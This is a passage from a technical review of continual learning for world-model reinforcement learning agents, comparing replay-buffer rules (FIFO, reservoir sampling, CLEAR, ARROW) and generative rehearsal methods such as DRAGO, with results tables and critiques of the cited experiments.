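| Two owners with different preferences take turns | Both sets of rewards, with some way to tell which applies | None |
| The model runs out of capacity | Those worth most to the robot's future tasks | Those it is least likely to need |

In the last case, the replaced predictions may still be true. Losing them is a disadvantage, but it is a mistake only if the robot would have gained more by keeping them than by learning what replaced them. Judging that requires some idea of where the robot will go next.

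The distinction also affects how researchers should measure forgetting. Testing a model on recorded transitions works if the environment has stayed the same. But after the motor weakens, a model that has learned the arm's new behaviour will do worse on last year's recordings than a model that has not been updated since then. To find out whether the model has forgotten the kitchen, researchers have to take the robot back there and record new transitions.

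## How much can a small store of past experience protect?

A replay buffer that holds a few per cent of an agent's experience can preserve much of its performance on old tasks, but only if it includes experience from those tasks. Dreamer's standard first-in-first-out (FIFO) buffer discards experience from the oldest tasks first.

### Two rules for a full buffer

A FIFO buffer admits every new item and removes the oldest. *Reservoir sampling* admits new items less and less often. If the buffer has room for $n$ items, the $t$-th item to arrive enters with probability

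$$\min(n/t,\,1)$$

and replaces a stored item chosen at random. This keeps the buffer a uniform sample of everything so far. To see why, suppose each of the first $t$ items has the same chance, $n/t$, of being in the buffer. The next item enters with probability $n/(t+1)$ and then removes any particular stored item with probability $1/n$, so each stored item survives with probability $t/(t+1)$. Multiplying this by $n/t$ gives $n/(t+1)$, which is also the newcomer's chance.

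Suppose a household robot can store 100 episodes and records 100 in each of four rooms, one room after another. A first-in, first-out (FIFO) buffer would end up with only episodes from the fourth room. Reservoir sampling would keep an average of 25 from each room, with a standard deviation of about four. It doesn't need room labels or a signal when the robot changes rooms.

The reservoir's disadvantage is that it leaves out most new experience. Only about 29 of the fourth room's 100 episodes ever enter it, so a world model trained only on the reservoir gets little data from the room where the robot is working.

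Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, therefore kept a small FIFO buffer beside a long-term one. Their agent, a model-free Q-learner, learned to drive through five kinds of simulated road intersection. With a FIFO buffer of 1,000 experiences alone, it forgot earlier intersections. They then compared four rules for filling the long-term buffer:

- *Surprise* kept the experiences with the largest prediction errors.
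- *Reward* kept those with the largest returns, positive or negative.
- *Distribution matching* kept a uniform random sample, using reservoir sampling.
- *Coverage maximisation* kept experiences that had few close neighbours in the buffer.

The agent still forgot when stored experiences were selected by surprise or reward. Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprising experiences are poor at preserving what the network has learned because they reflect what it has not yet learned. Distribution matching and coverage maximisation both prevented forgetting, with distribution matching doing slightly better. A long-term buffer performed acceptably alone, but better when combined with the FIFO buffer.

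### CLEAR

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) showed that replay could nearly eliminate forgetting in a larger model-free agent. Its method, CLEAR, usually trains on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. CLEAR needs no task labels, and it replaces stored experience by reservoir sampling once the buffer is full.

Replaying old experience to a policy is awkward because an older version of the policy chose the actions. CLEAR corrects for this with a method called V-trace, which weights each replayed step by

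$$\rho = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\right)$$

where μ is the probability that the old policy gave the recorded action, π is the current policy's probability for it, and $\bar\rho$ is a cap. If the old policy chose an action 80% of the time and the current one would choose it 20% of the time, the weight is 0.25. CLEAR also uses *behavioural cloning* on replayed steps: it penalises the network for moving away from the action probabilities and value estimates stored with them. A one-step world model does not need the V-trace correction. What happens when a robot pulls the dishwasher handle does not depend on which policy decided to pull it.

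The main tests rotated the agent through three first-person tasks in a simulated 3D environment. On one of them, its average reward over all of training was 17.99 without CLEAR and 31.40 with it. A network trained on all three tasks at once averaged 32.35. CLEAR without behavioural cloning averaged 28.66, so most of the benefit came from replay.

CLEAR's buffer could be much smaller than the agent's history. In a run of 900 million frames, buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames performed about equally well. A buffer of 5 million frames, or one in every 180, led to slightly more forgetting. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted the few examples it was repeatedly trained on.

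"Experience Replay for Continual Learning" also tested whether a filling buffer made new tasks harder to learn, by introducing an extra task at different points in the rotation. CLEAR learned it equally well early or late. When the agent trained only on replayed data, it learned the extra task less well the later it appeared, because that task made up less of the buffer. This supports Isele and Cosgun's decision to reserve some training for recent experience. However, the agent had the help of old tasks returning in the rotation, which may not happen for a lifelong agent.

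### Continual-Dreamer

Kessler and colleagues applied these ideas to world models. They tested DreamerV2 with several replay rules, with and without Plan2Explore's exploration bonus, and named the version with reservoir sampling Continual-Dreamer.

The easier benchmark used three tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The tasks were unlocking a door with a key, finding a way through walls and crossing lava, and the agent had 750,000 steps on each. DreamerV2 with its standard FIFO buffer reached an average performance of 0.72, compared with 0.03 for CLEAR. With ten times as many steps, CLEAR reached 0.64. The world-model agent learned much faster, but this result is weak evidence about how small a buffer can be, because DreamerV2's buffer held 2 million of the 2.25 million steps and discarded only a third of the first task.

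The harder MiniHack benchmark was also a tougher test of the buffer, which could hold only a million steps. The four tasks, set in two kinds of room and at two river crossings, lasted a million steps each, so a FIFO buffer ends with only the last task, as in the smaller four-room robot example. DreamerV2 forgot some of what it had learned in the rooms. Reservoir sampling reduced forgetting most reliably, and Continual-Dreamer had a higher average return than CLEAR, which never learned the hardest river task.

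The other replay rules helped less:

| Rule | Result on MiniHack |
|---|---|
| Keep episodes unlike those already stored | Less forgetting, but average performance rose without Plan2Explore and fell with it |
| Train more often on episodes where the model was uncertain | Low performance and high forgetting |
| Train more often on episodes with high reward | No better than choosing at random |
| Reservoir, with half of each batch favouring recent episodes | More forgetting; average performance was unchanged without Plan2Explore and fell with it |

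The uncertainty and reward rules selected training data from a FIFO buffer, and no such rule can replay a task after the buffer has discarded its data.

On a longer sequence of eight MiniHack tasks, CLEAR remembered the earliest tasks best but struggled with the last four, while the DreamerV2 agents learned most of the later ones. Enlarging DreamerV2's buffer had a similar effect, reducing forgetting but impairing new learning. With buffers of only 10,000 or 100,000 steps on MiniGrid, DreamerV2 performed poorly, and with Plan2Explore it could not learn at all.

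A uniform sample also divides its space among tasks in proportion to the time the agent spent on each. Kessler and colleagues tested this weakness by training an agent for 400,000 steps in a room, then for 2.4 million at a river, with a buffer that held 400,000 steps. On average, a reservoir would keep about 57,000 steps from the room, or 14% of the buffer. The agent forgot the room much as it did with a FIFO buffer.

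Keeping unusual episodes should help when one task lasts much longer than another, because the selection ignores task length. Isele and Cosgun trained an agent for 2,000 steps on a right turn and 25,000 on a six-lane crossing. The agent retained the right turn better with coverage maximisation, which keeps unusual episodes, than with distribution matching. In the MiniHack test, coverage maximisation saved too few episodes from the room task to prevent forgetting. The result depends on how the buffer measures similarity. The MiniHack buffer compared episodes using the output of a fixed network, which was similar for episodes from different tasks.

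### WMAR and ARROW

Two later systems combine Isele and Cosgun's pair of buffers with DreamerV3. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo, 2024) introduced WMAR (World Models with Augmented Replay). Its successor, ARROW (Alyahya and colleagues), uses the same buffer design on longer sequences of tasks.

The design divides $2^{19}$ observations, about 524,000, equally between the two buffers:

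1. The agent cuts its experience into chunks of 512 steps. Whole episodes can be so long that a few of them would fill a small buffer.
2. Each new chunk enters the FIFO buffer, which holds 512 chunks.
3. The chunk also receives a random number. The long-term buffer keeps the 512 chunks with the highest numbers, which is another way to carry out reservoir sampling.
4. For each training batch, the agent picks one of the two buffers with equal probability and draws the whole batch from it.

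The world model, actor and critic otherwise follow DreamerV3. The comparison agent is Alyahya and colleagues' own implementation of DreamerV3, which stores all $2^{19}$ observations in one FIFO buffer.

WMAR had a median forgetting of 0.071 on four Atari games that share little (Ms. Pac-Man, Boxing, Crazy Climber and Frostbite), compared with 0.665 for DreamerV3, though it still forgot much of Crazy Climber. By the end, only 12.5% of WMAR's training samples came from the first game, because half of all samples came from the long-term buffer and a quarter of those were from that game.

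The 12.5% share of the data was slightly smaller than the room's expected 14% share in the MiniHack test, where the agent forgot. An old task's share of the data is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will retain it. The two experiments differed in their games, version of Dreamer, and training time per task.

### Why DreamerV3 fails in ARROW's test

ARROW's main test uses six Atari games, WMAR's four plus Seaquest and Enduro. The agent trains on each for about 1.47 million frames before moving to the next. DreamerV3's buffer holds 0.52 million frames, so by 36% of the way through a new game it contains nothing from the previous one. For the remaining 64%, neither world-model training nor the imagined rollouts use any data from earlier games.

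The FIFO half of ARROW's buffer loses the old game's data twice as fast as a full-size FIFO buffer would, but the long-term half keeps some data from every game. After six games, the long-term half holds about 85 chunks per game, or 44,000 frames, which is 3% of what the agent saw of each game.

The failure therefore depends on the buffer's size as well as its rule for discarding observations. Alyahya and colleagues used a buffer half the size of the $2^{20}$ observations they report for the original DreamerV3 setup. At the original size, a FIFO buffer would lose the last of the previous game's frames 71% of the way into the new game, so each game would still end with nothing stored from earlier ones. Keeping any of the first game until the end of the sixth would require a buffer of about 7.4 million frames. The experiment shows how best to use a small buffer, but it does not show that DreamerV3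 would forget as much with a much larger one.

Alyahya and colleagues ran the games in two orders, and did the same with six variants of the platform game CoinRun. The variants change the game's appearance, for example by removing the background, but not its rules. The table gives medians over five runs. Final average is average performance after the last task, and a score of 1 matches an ARROW agent trained on one task alone.

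| Test | Agent | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, default order | ARROW | 0.115 | −0.190 | 0.553 |
| | DreamerV3 | 2.263 | 0.612 | −0.029 |
| Atari, reversed | ARROW | 0.264 | −0.092 | 0.811 |
| | DreamerV3 | 0.893 | −0.299 | 0.012 |
| CoinRun, default order | ARROW | 0.154 | 0.257 | 0.672 |
| | DreamerV3 | 0.416 | 0.503 | 0.847 |
| CoinRun, reversed | ARROW | −0.062 | 0.449 | 1.121 |
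| | DreamerV3 | 0.340 | 0.578 | 0.888 |

On Atari, ARROW kept more than half of single-task performance in both task orders, while DreamerV3 finished at the level of random play. ARROW's advantage was smaller on CoinRun, where practice on one variant also exercises skills that the others need, so an agent can retain those skills without stored examples.

### How forgetting can exceed 1

Forgetting can exceed 1 when an agent beats the reference agent before it forgets. Suppose random play earns 0 points in a game and the reference agent earns 300. An agent that reaches 1,500 points has a normalised score of 5, and if it then falls back to random play, its forgetting is 5.

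DreamerV3 did something similar on Frostbite, where its scores were unusually high for reasons Alyahya and colleagues leave to future work. It also peaked above ARROW on Seaquest. An agent that only matched the reference on each game and then lost everything would have an average forgetting of 5/6, or 0.83, because it would have had no time to forget the final game. DreamerV3's score of 0.893 in the reversed order is close to that. The twentyfold gap in the default order therefore reflects both how much DreamerV3 lost and how high its scores had been. The final averages, 0.553 and −0.029, better show what each agent could still do.

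DreamerV3's advantage in learning new Atari games may also come largely from its performance on Frostbite when that game comes last. Its forward transfer of 0.612, compared with −0.190 for ARROW, suggests that it learned new games faster. In WMAR's test, Yang and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's lead in forward transfer to its high score on Frostbite, the last of the four games. In ARROW's test with the order reversed, DreamerV3's forward transfer fell to −0.299, below ARROW's.

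### Where DreamerV3 did better

On CoinRun, DreamerV3 had higher forward transfer than ARROW in both task orders. In the default order, it also finished with a higher average score, 0.847 against 0.672, although it forgot more. Adding the loss from forgetting back to the final score gives an average score just after training on each variant of about 1.26 for DreamerV3 and 0.83 for ARROW. These sums are approximate because each figure is a separate median.

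ARROW learned each variant more slowly, as expected from an agent that spends half its updates on a sample of its whole history. Alyahya and colleagues emphasise worst-case accuracy, which counts each old task at its lowest point, and ARROW led on that measure in every CoinRun test. A robot that must never drop below a certain standard in the kitchen would benefit from ARROW's steadiness. If only average performance at the end mattered, this result would favour DreamerV3.

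The default order also ends with an awkward variant in which the camera does not stay centred on the player. ARROW's scores on the earlier variants dropped during that last stage. When the same variant came first, ARROW had no net forgetting and finished ahead of DreamerV3.

### When old tasks come back

Alyahya and colleagues ran a two-round version of the test, with half the usual training per round, and measured how much performance on each task had dropped by the time the agent returned to it. On Atari, the median drop was 0.081 for ARROW and 1.121 for DreamerV3. On CoinRun, the median drop was 0.023 for ARROW and 0.184 for DreamerV3.

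ARROW finished the second round of Atari with an average of 0.689, compared with 0.014 for DreamerV3. ARROW's scores were 2.45 times as high as after the first round, whereas DreamerV3 did not regain its earlier scores. Alyahya and colleagues suggest that ARROW had built better representations by training on several games together. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the first round may have been too short, so the second was partly more practice. ARROW's low forward transfer in the first round (−0.335) fits this explanation.

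On CoinRun, both agents improved by similar proportions in the second round, but ARROW's final average was much higher, at 1.158 compared with 0.535 for DreamerV3.

### How much of the buffer should be long-term?

Alyahya and colleagues kept the total buffer size fixed and varied how they divided it. The first row of this table shows DreamerV3, which has no long-term buffer. All results are medians for the default task order.

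| Long-term share | Atari forgetting | Atari forward transfer | Atari final average | CoinRun forgetting | CoinRun final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (DreamerV3) | 2.263 | 0.612 | −0.029 | 0.416 | 0.847 |
| 25% | 0.341 | −0.087 | 1.256 | −0.049 | 1.038 |
| 50% | 0.115 | −0.190 | 0.553 | 0.154 | 0.672 |
| 75% | 0.019 | −0.470 | 0.711 | 0.030 | 0.937 |

On Atari, each increase in the long-term buffer's share lowered both forgetting and forward transfer, the expected trade-off between stability and plasticity. The largest change came from having any long-term buffer. With a 25% share, the buffer held about 1.5% of the frames from each game by the end, enough to remove most of the measured forgetting.

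The CoinRun results don't follow this pattern. The equal split that ARROW uses did worst, and the other two splits both finished above DreamerV3. Nothing in the design explains why a half should be worse than a quarter or three quarters, so the differences may be chance. Alyahya and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, noting that the gaps between splits were about as large as the gaps between runs of the same split. ARROW's worse result than DreamerV3 here is therefore weak evidence against the method.

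The sweep stops at 75%, and ARROW's experiments include no agent with only a reservoir, so they cannot show how much the FIFO half contributes. They also do not compare ARROW with CLEAR, because Alyahya and colleagues judged a buffer of half a million observations too far below the 5 million or more with which CLEAR had been tested.

### How firm are the results?

Five runs per setting are enough to establish the large Atari difference in the default order, where the middle half of ARROW's forgetting scores ran from 0.093 to 0.219 and DreamerV3's from 2.062 to 2.732. The difference is less clear in the reversed order, where ARROW's median was 0.264 but the middle half of its scores extended to 1.012, above DreamerV3's median of 0.893. At least one of ARROW's five runs therefore forgot heavily by this measure, though a run that first reached very high scores could forget heavily and still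 finish well. These results also cover only two of the 720 possible task orders.

The Atari results depend on preparation that a lifelong agent could not do. An ARROW agent trained on a single game scores about 90 points on Boxing and about 109,000 on Crazy Climber. Yang and colleagues found that when rewards differed between tasks by a factor of about 100, WMAR learned only the task with the larger rewards. They think these rewards dominated the actor's updates. Both teams therefore multiplied each game's rewards by a fixed number, such as 1 for Boxing and 0.001 for Crazy Climber. They also tried an automatic, non-linear adjustment, but it hurt performance on single games.

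Alyahya and colleagues chose each game's reward multiplier from earlier runs on that game alone. The agent receives no task label, but someone has to know the games in advance and apply the right multiplier to each. A robot that met a new kind of task would have no earlier run from which to set one. CoinRun needed no scaling because all its variants have the same rewards.

Both teams attribute the retained skills to a world model that stayed accurate on old tasks, but they report only returns, not the model's accuracy. Returns also depend on the actor, which Nijjer found can forget a task that the world model still covers, even when the buffer discards nothing.

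### Every fixed buffer thins out

Yang et al. and Alyahya et al. both acknowledge that a fixed-size buffer must lose old samples as tasks accumulate. The rate of loss can be calculated for ARROW, whose long-term buffer holds 512 chunks and supplies half of all batches. If all tasks are equally long, each of n tasks keeps 512/n chunks on average.

| Tasks so far | Expected chunks per task | Share of training data from each old task | Chance that a given task has no chunk left |
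|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85 | 8.3% | Practically zero |
| 20 | 26 | 2.5% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.1% | 36% |

The table does not show when forgetting would begin, which would depend on how much the tasks have in common. No one has run ARROW on more than six tasks. A hundred kitchens with similar cupboards might need only a few chunks each, because chunks from one kitchen would help preserve predictions about the others. If the tasks were a hundred unrelated games, chunks from one would not help with the others, and five chunks (2,560 frames) might be too few to represent a game. The world model might also overfit, because it would train on the same few chunks repeatedly.

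If the long-term buffer grew in proportion to the number of tasks, it would keep 85 chunks for each task, but each old task's share of the training data would still shrink unless the agent also trained more. A larger buffer would also keep more of the recordings that have since become false.

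## Can a world model rehearse from memories it generates itself?

A world model can generate examples of its old experience and train on them alongside new data, so the agent doesn't have to store the originals. Researchers call this *generative rehearsal*, pseudo-rehearsal or generative replay. At best, it preserves what the model had learned about an old task, including any mistakes.

The procedure has four steps, which the agent repeats for each new task:

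1. Save a frozen copy of the model as it stands at the end of the old task.
2. Generate inputs that resemble the old experience, such as a position in the kitchen and a movement of the arm.
3. Run the frozen copy on each generated input and treat its prediction as the correct answer.
4. Train the current model on these pairs, mixed with real data from the new task.

The living-room data lacks the correct answers for the kitchen, so the frozen copy supplies them. In the earlier two-weight example, a model learned that input A, (1, 1), has the answer 1, then forgot this while learning that input B, (1, 0), has the answer 2. The table shows what happens if the model trains on B and one generated input until it fits both as well as it can.

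| Generated input | Frozen copy's answer | Final prediction at A (target 1) | Final prediction at B (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.625 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

A perfect copy of A removes the forgetting completely, and a slightly wrong one removes most of it. Rehearsal fails in the last row because the generated input is B itself, which the frozen copy of the old model never learned, so that model's wrong prediction conflicts with the correct one. The generator therefore has to produce inputs from situations that the old model predicted well.

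### An early test on Atari games

Beginning with Robins in 1995, early researchers on pseudo-rehearsal fed random patterns to small networks and recorded the outputs. This method does not carry over easily to images, because random pixels look nothing like a real scene. In *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal*, Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly (2019) used the world model itself as the generator. A world model also has the advantage of producing whole sequences, whereas an image generator produces separate frames with no actions connecting them.

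Their system followed Ha and Schmidhuber's design. An encoder compressed each 64-by-64 image into 32 numbers, and a recurrent network predicted the next code, the reward and whether the episode would end. To generate a memory, the researchers drew a random code, reset the recurrent network's hidden state and picked a random action. The frozen network then predicted the next code, a frozen controller chose the next action, and these two steps repeated to produce a rollout. The current network trained on one generated rollout for every real one.

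The main experiment used the games River Raid, Tutankham and Crazy Climber. Each game had 900 recorded rollouts of random play for training and 100 for testing. The network trained on each game for 30 passes, split into three periods of random length, with the games in random order. Ketz and colleagues repeated this ten times with different orders, with and without rehearsal. The prediction loss on held-out rollouts, summed over training, was significantly lower with rehearsal for all three games. Results for the controller, which rehearsed on the same rollouts, were mixed.

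This is direct evidence that rehearsal protects a world model's predictions, but the test was easier than lifelong learning in two ways. The encoder had already trained on images from all three games and then stayed fixed, an advantage that a lifelong agent would not have. The games also repeated, so the generated rollouts only had to preserve what the model had learned about each game until it trained on that game again.

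In a second experiment, the network learned six games once each, and rehearsal still prevented most of the forgetting. Ketz and colleagues estimated which game each generated frame resembled. The frames covered the earlier games fairly well but not evenly, and games with a larger share of the frames tended to lose less accuracy (rank correlation of −0.58). Without task labels, the system had no simple way to even out the shares.

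A third experiment used 13 games with two training periods each. The network could learn more than ten games, but its performance on some deteriorated when their training periods were far apart or the first one came late. Even in the three-game test, loss rose slightly despite rehearsal, and the researchers warned that this could accumulate over hundreds of tasks.

### A separate latent distribution for each task

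*Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with a Life-Long World Model* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines generated replay with a world model that can represent different dynamics in different tasks. This deals with the conflict that Liu and colleagues call task-indexed dynamics. For example, the same push might move a box one centimetre in one task and three in another. The model uses a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves), so it can put a peak at each distance. A task variable indicates which dynamics apply, so the agent has to know its current task.

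Replay preserves the mixture while the model learns new tasks. If replay worked perfectly, the model could simulate every task so far, and the agent could practise all of them in imagination. Pan and colleagues make this their key assumption.

Even then, the critic's overestimates of action values in old tasks would go uncorrected, because the agent no longer acts in those tasks and sees the poor results. Pan and colleagues address this with exploratory-conservative behaviour learning. In reinforcement learning, conservative methods generally keep value estimates low for actions that the data does not support, so that the policy doesn't come to prefer them by mistake.

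The full system clearly outperformed straightforward combinations of existing continual learning and visual reinforcement learning methods on visual control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. That comparison tests the mixture, the replay and the value learning together, so it does not measure how much replay contributed.

### How DRAGO works

Sun and colleagues test generative rehearsal more closely with DRAGO, a method they designed for agents that keep no old data. The same work appears in the conference proceedings as *Knowledge Retention in Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The tasks share the same dynamics but differ in their rewards and starting points. Each task takes the agent to a mostly separate part of the world, as when a robot works first in the kitchen and then in the living room.

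DRAGO trains its dynamics model $T_i$ on task $i$ with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,\|s'-T_i(s,a)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\,\|T_{\text{old}}(\hat s,\hat a)-T_i(\hat s,\hat a)\|^2$$

The first term is the prediction error on the current task. In the second term, $\hat s$ and $\hat a$ are a generated state and action, and $T_{\text{old}}$ is the frozen model from the end of the previous task. The weight λ sets how much the old predictions count. One frozen model covers all the earlier tasks, so the number of stored networks does not grow.

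The generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each state and action into a short code and the other reconstructs them from that code. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve, so a random draw from that curve should decode into a plausible state and action. The generator produces actions as well as states because random movements of a robot's joints might not correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

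A generator trained only on living-room data would itself forget the kitchen. DRAGO therefore retrains it on a mix of real data from the current task and examples from the previous generator. DRAGO trains the dynamics model on generated data only once every 10 or 20 steps, to limit the effect of bad examples.

The second part of DRAGO sends the agent to look for places that its world model is forgetting. It compares the frozen model's prediction error, $e_{\text{old}}$, with the current model's, $e_{\text{new}}$, on each real step. The formula in the paper simplifies to

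$$r = \frac{1}{1+e_{\text{old}}}-\frac{\alpha}{1+e_{\text{new}}}$$

with α set to 0.5. The errors in this example are invented:

| Where the robot is | Old model's error | Current model's error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kitchen corner the current model has forgotten | 0.1 | 4 | 0.81 |
| A hallway both models predict well | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| A room neither model knows | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| A part of the living room only the current model knows | 4 | 0.1 | −0.25 |

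The forgotten corner earns the most, whereas a bonus based on disagreement between networks could miss it.

Sun and colleagues train a separate policy, the reviewer, on this reward, while another policy, the learner, works on the task. The two take turns in the environment for equal numbers of steps, and both supply data to the shared dynamics model. When the researchers instead gave one policy both rewards, its return on the third training task fell from 624.09 to 330.73, because the reviewer's reward drew it away from the task. With separate policies, DRAGO learned its training tasks about as well as plain continual training did.

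The reviewer helps only when the agent can return to places it has already visited. A robot that has moved to another household cannot revisit its first kitchen, so it would have to rely on the generator.

### What the dynamics model retained

The clearest test of forgetting used a 27-by-27 grid divided into four rooms. The agent learned to reach a goal in each room in turn. After each task, Sun and colleagues mapped the model's prediction error across the whole grid.

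In the maps of prediction accuracy, the model given plain continual training was accurate only around the current task. DRAGO's model stayed accurate in most of the areas it had learned before, so its accurate region grew from task to task. With the reviewer but no generated data, the model kept some of its earlier accuracy after the third and fourth tasks, though less than with both. The maps show prediction accuracy directly, but they only allow a visual comparison and don't quantify how much accuracy each method preserved.

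The researchers then tested whether the retained model helped the agent with 12 new tasks that combined parts of the old ones, such as going from one goal's room to a different room, or switching a simulated two-legged robot from walking to running. The agent kept its dynamics model but started again with new reward, value and policy networks. DRAGO performed best overall across the grid, the two-legged robot and a running robot called Cheetah. On one Cheetah task, jumping while running backward, an agent that started from scratch did best.

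Sun and colleagues also tested how well the agent relearned old tasks. After the walker had learned to run, walk, stand and walk backward, they retrained it on the first three for 40,000 steps, keeping only its world model. DRAGO scored 371 on running against 301 for plain continual training, 741 against 686 on walking, and 871 against 464 on standing. An intact world model thus made old skills quicker to relearn, though the test does not show whether the agent could still perform them without retraining.

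### Generated data against stored data

Rehearsal from a generator is worthwhile only if it works better than storing a few real examples in the same space. Sun and colleagues tested this in the grid world by comparing DRAGO with an agent whose replay buffer was as large as DRAGO's generator. They also tested a version of Ketz and colleagues' method that had no reviewer and kept its pretrained generator fixed. On the transfer tasks, DRAGO reached higher returns or improved faster than both. The error maps also showed that the stored-data agent retained less knowledge than DRAGO.

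The comparison gave DRAGO two advantages. The buffer was allowed only as much storage as DRAGO's generator, although DRAGO also stores a frozen copy of the dynamics model. DRAGO also had a reviewer to collect fresh data from old rooms, which the stored-data agent lacked, so the result does not isolate the effect of generated examples.

The answer may also depend on how large each observation is. A generator with a million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 4 megabytes. The same space holds about 325 uncompressed images of 64 by 64 pixels, but about 16,700 transitions of 60 numbers each. Continual Bench's states are small enough that the entire stored sample that prevented much of the forgetting there would fit in this space. The case for a generator is therefore stronger for a robot with a camera. But images are harder to generate accurately, and DRAGO's generator produces compact states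 rather than images. Sun and colleagues suggest diffusion models for more complex observations, and other researchers have since tried rehearsal with large video models.

A generator does not clearly solve the privacy problem either, since a good one would reproduce scenes from the kitchen on demand.

### Twenty episodes on a new task

Sun and colleagues also measured how well each agent did after only 20 episodes on a new task. In the table, EWC is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights. The scores are mean returns with standard deviations.

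| New task | DRAGO | EWC | Continual training | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, jump to run | 106.78 ± 32.01 | 54.72 ± 62.72 | 93.96 ± 39.29 | 26.54 ± 2.67 |
| Cheetah, jump and run | 248.92 ± 15.38 | 156.98 ± 99.68 | 128.58 ± 100.14 | 182.77 ± 28.58 |
| Cheetah, jump to backward | 331.85 ± 11.05 | 29.93 ± 7.15 | 73.98 ± 38.45 | 45.15 ± 4.92 |
| Cheetah, jump and backward | 147.30 ± 34.29 | 117.92 ± 1.20 | 140.82 ± 28.00 | 129.75 ± 20.44 |
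| Walker, walk to run | 332.38 ± 20.07 | 287.02 ± 37.80 | 229.14 ± 33.71 | 52.11 ± 3.41 |
| Walker, run to backward | 145.98 ± 17.96 | 150.19 ± 2.77 | 128.56 ± 9.47 | 60.49 ± 9.40 |
| Walker, backward to run | 229.79 ± 9.77 | 254.09 ± 70.29 | 241.39 ± 42.64 | 40.76 ± 18.34 |
| Walker, stand to run | 265.50 ± 8.40 | 177.02 ± 62.48 | 182.71 ± 30.74 | 64.02 ± 31.54 |

DRAGO scored highest on six of the eight tasks. Its lead was largest on Cheetah's "jump to backward", where its score was more than four times that of plain continual training. On two of the six ("jump to run" and "jump and backward"), the gap to the runner-up was small compared with the spread between runs. On Walker's "backward to run", DRAGO came third.

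Some of DRAGO's advantage might come from better exploration in general, regardless of what the reviewer explores. Adding a general curiosity bonus to plain continual training raised its score on jump to backward from 73.98 to 133.81, still far below DRAGO's. DRAGO also led on the other three Cheetah tasks. But the curiosity agent had only one policy collecting data, so this comparison does not rule out a benefit from the reviewer's additional steps.

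The table also conflicts with a conclusion Sun and colleagues draw from their longer transfer tests, that continual training "constantly performs worse" than starting from scratch. They take this as a sign of severe plasticity loss. After 20 episodes, however, continual training was ahead on seven of the eight tasks, all but Cheetah's jump and run, and often by a wide margin. On Walker's backward to run, it scored 241.39 against 40.76.

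Both results could be correct if an old world model helps the agent at first but later hinders it, as a network with reduced plasticity might. But the claim does not hold in general, since even a forgetful world model was usually better than none when the agent had little time to learn.

### Copies of copies

Every generator after the first learns about old tasks from its predecessor's output. The first trains on real kitchen data. The second trains on real living room data and generated kitchen data, and the third learns about the kitchen from the second's output. Any detail that one generator leaves out is missing from the training data of all later ones.

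If, for example, each round of retraining preserved 95% of what the generator could reproduce about the kitchen, about 60% ($0.95^{10}$) would remain after ten rounds.

The generator may also produce fewer and fewer kitchen examples, even if each one is perfect. DRAGO's training procedure gives equal weight to a batch of real data and a batch of generated data. If the batches are the same size and the generator reproduces that mixture exactly, half of its output will come from the newest task and a quarter from the one before, and the first task's share will halve with each new task.

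| Rounds of retraining | Left at 95% per round | Left at 99% per round | First task's share of generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | Practically zero |

A reservoir buffer does much better on this last measure. After ten rounds it would have seen 11 tasks of equal length, and data from the first would still fill about 9% of the buffer. A generator could match that if its training gave more weight to generated data as the number of tasks grew, but the agent would then have to keep track of how many tasks it had seen.

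Errors in the frozen model's predictions also carry over from each copy to the next. If each new dynamics model misplaces the mug by another millimetre in the same direction, the error after ten tasks is a centimetre, compared with typically about 3 millimetres if the errors are independent and random. Better generated inputs would not fix this, because the current model would still be trained on wrong predictions.

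Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's memory may become "blurry" as tasks accumulate, and that it could stop producing some kinds of experience. They did not observe this, but suggest that their tasks may have been too few and too simple to reveal it. No sequence had more than four tasks, so the dynamics model never trained with a generator that had been retrained more than twice.

Real data from places the agent visited earlier would interrupt the chain of copies, and the researchers point out that the reviewer can provide it. In their algorithm, though, the reviewer's data goes to the dynamics model, while the generator trains only on the learner's data and examples from the previous generator. Training the generator on the reviewer's data as well would be a simple change for tasks where the agent can return to those places.

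### When to freeze the copy

DRAGO assumes that the agent knows when its task changes, because the agent saves the frozen models at that point. If the robot saved its copy after a week in the living room, the copy might already have forgotten part of the kitchen. Rehearsal would then preserve those errors unless new data forced a correction.

Ketz and colleagues describe their method as free of task labels, and the network receives no label for the game it is playing. But they saved new copies of the network at the end of each training period, so their experiment too relied on knowing when the game changed. The life-long world model needs even more information, because its task variable has to identify the task.

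An agent without such signals could save a copy on a fixed schedule. If it did so every night, there would be 365 rounds of copying in a year, and even if each round preserved 99%, less than 3% of the original would remain. Saving less often would mean fewer rounds but a greater risk of freezing a model that has already forgotten something. The agent could use a sudden rise in prediction error to decide when to save, as in the changepoint-detecting agent described earlier, but a gradual change might not produce one.

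The same frozen copy causes problems when the world changes. After a motor in a robot arm weakens, the old model still predicts the arm's former movements, and every generated example trains the new model to predict them too. DRAGO avoids this problem by assuming that the dynamics never change. A robot with ageing joints would need a way to decide which old predictions to stop rehearsing.

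## Can new updates be made to leave old predictions intact?

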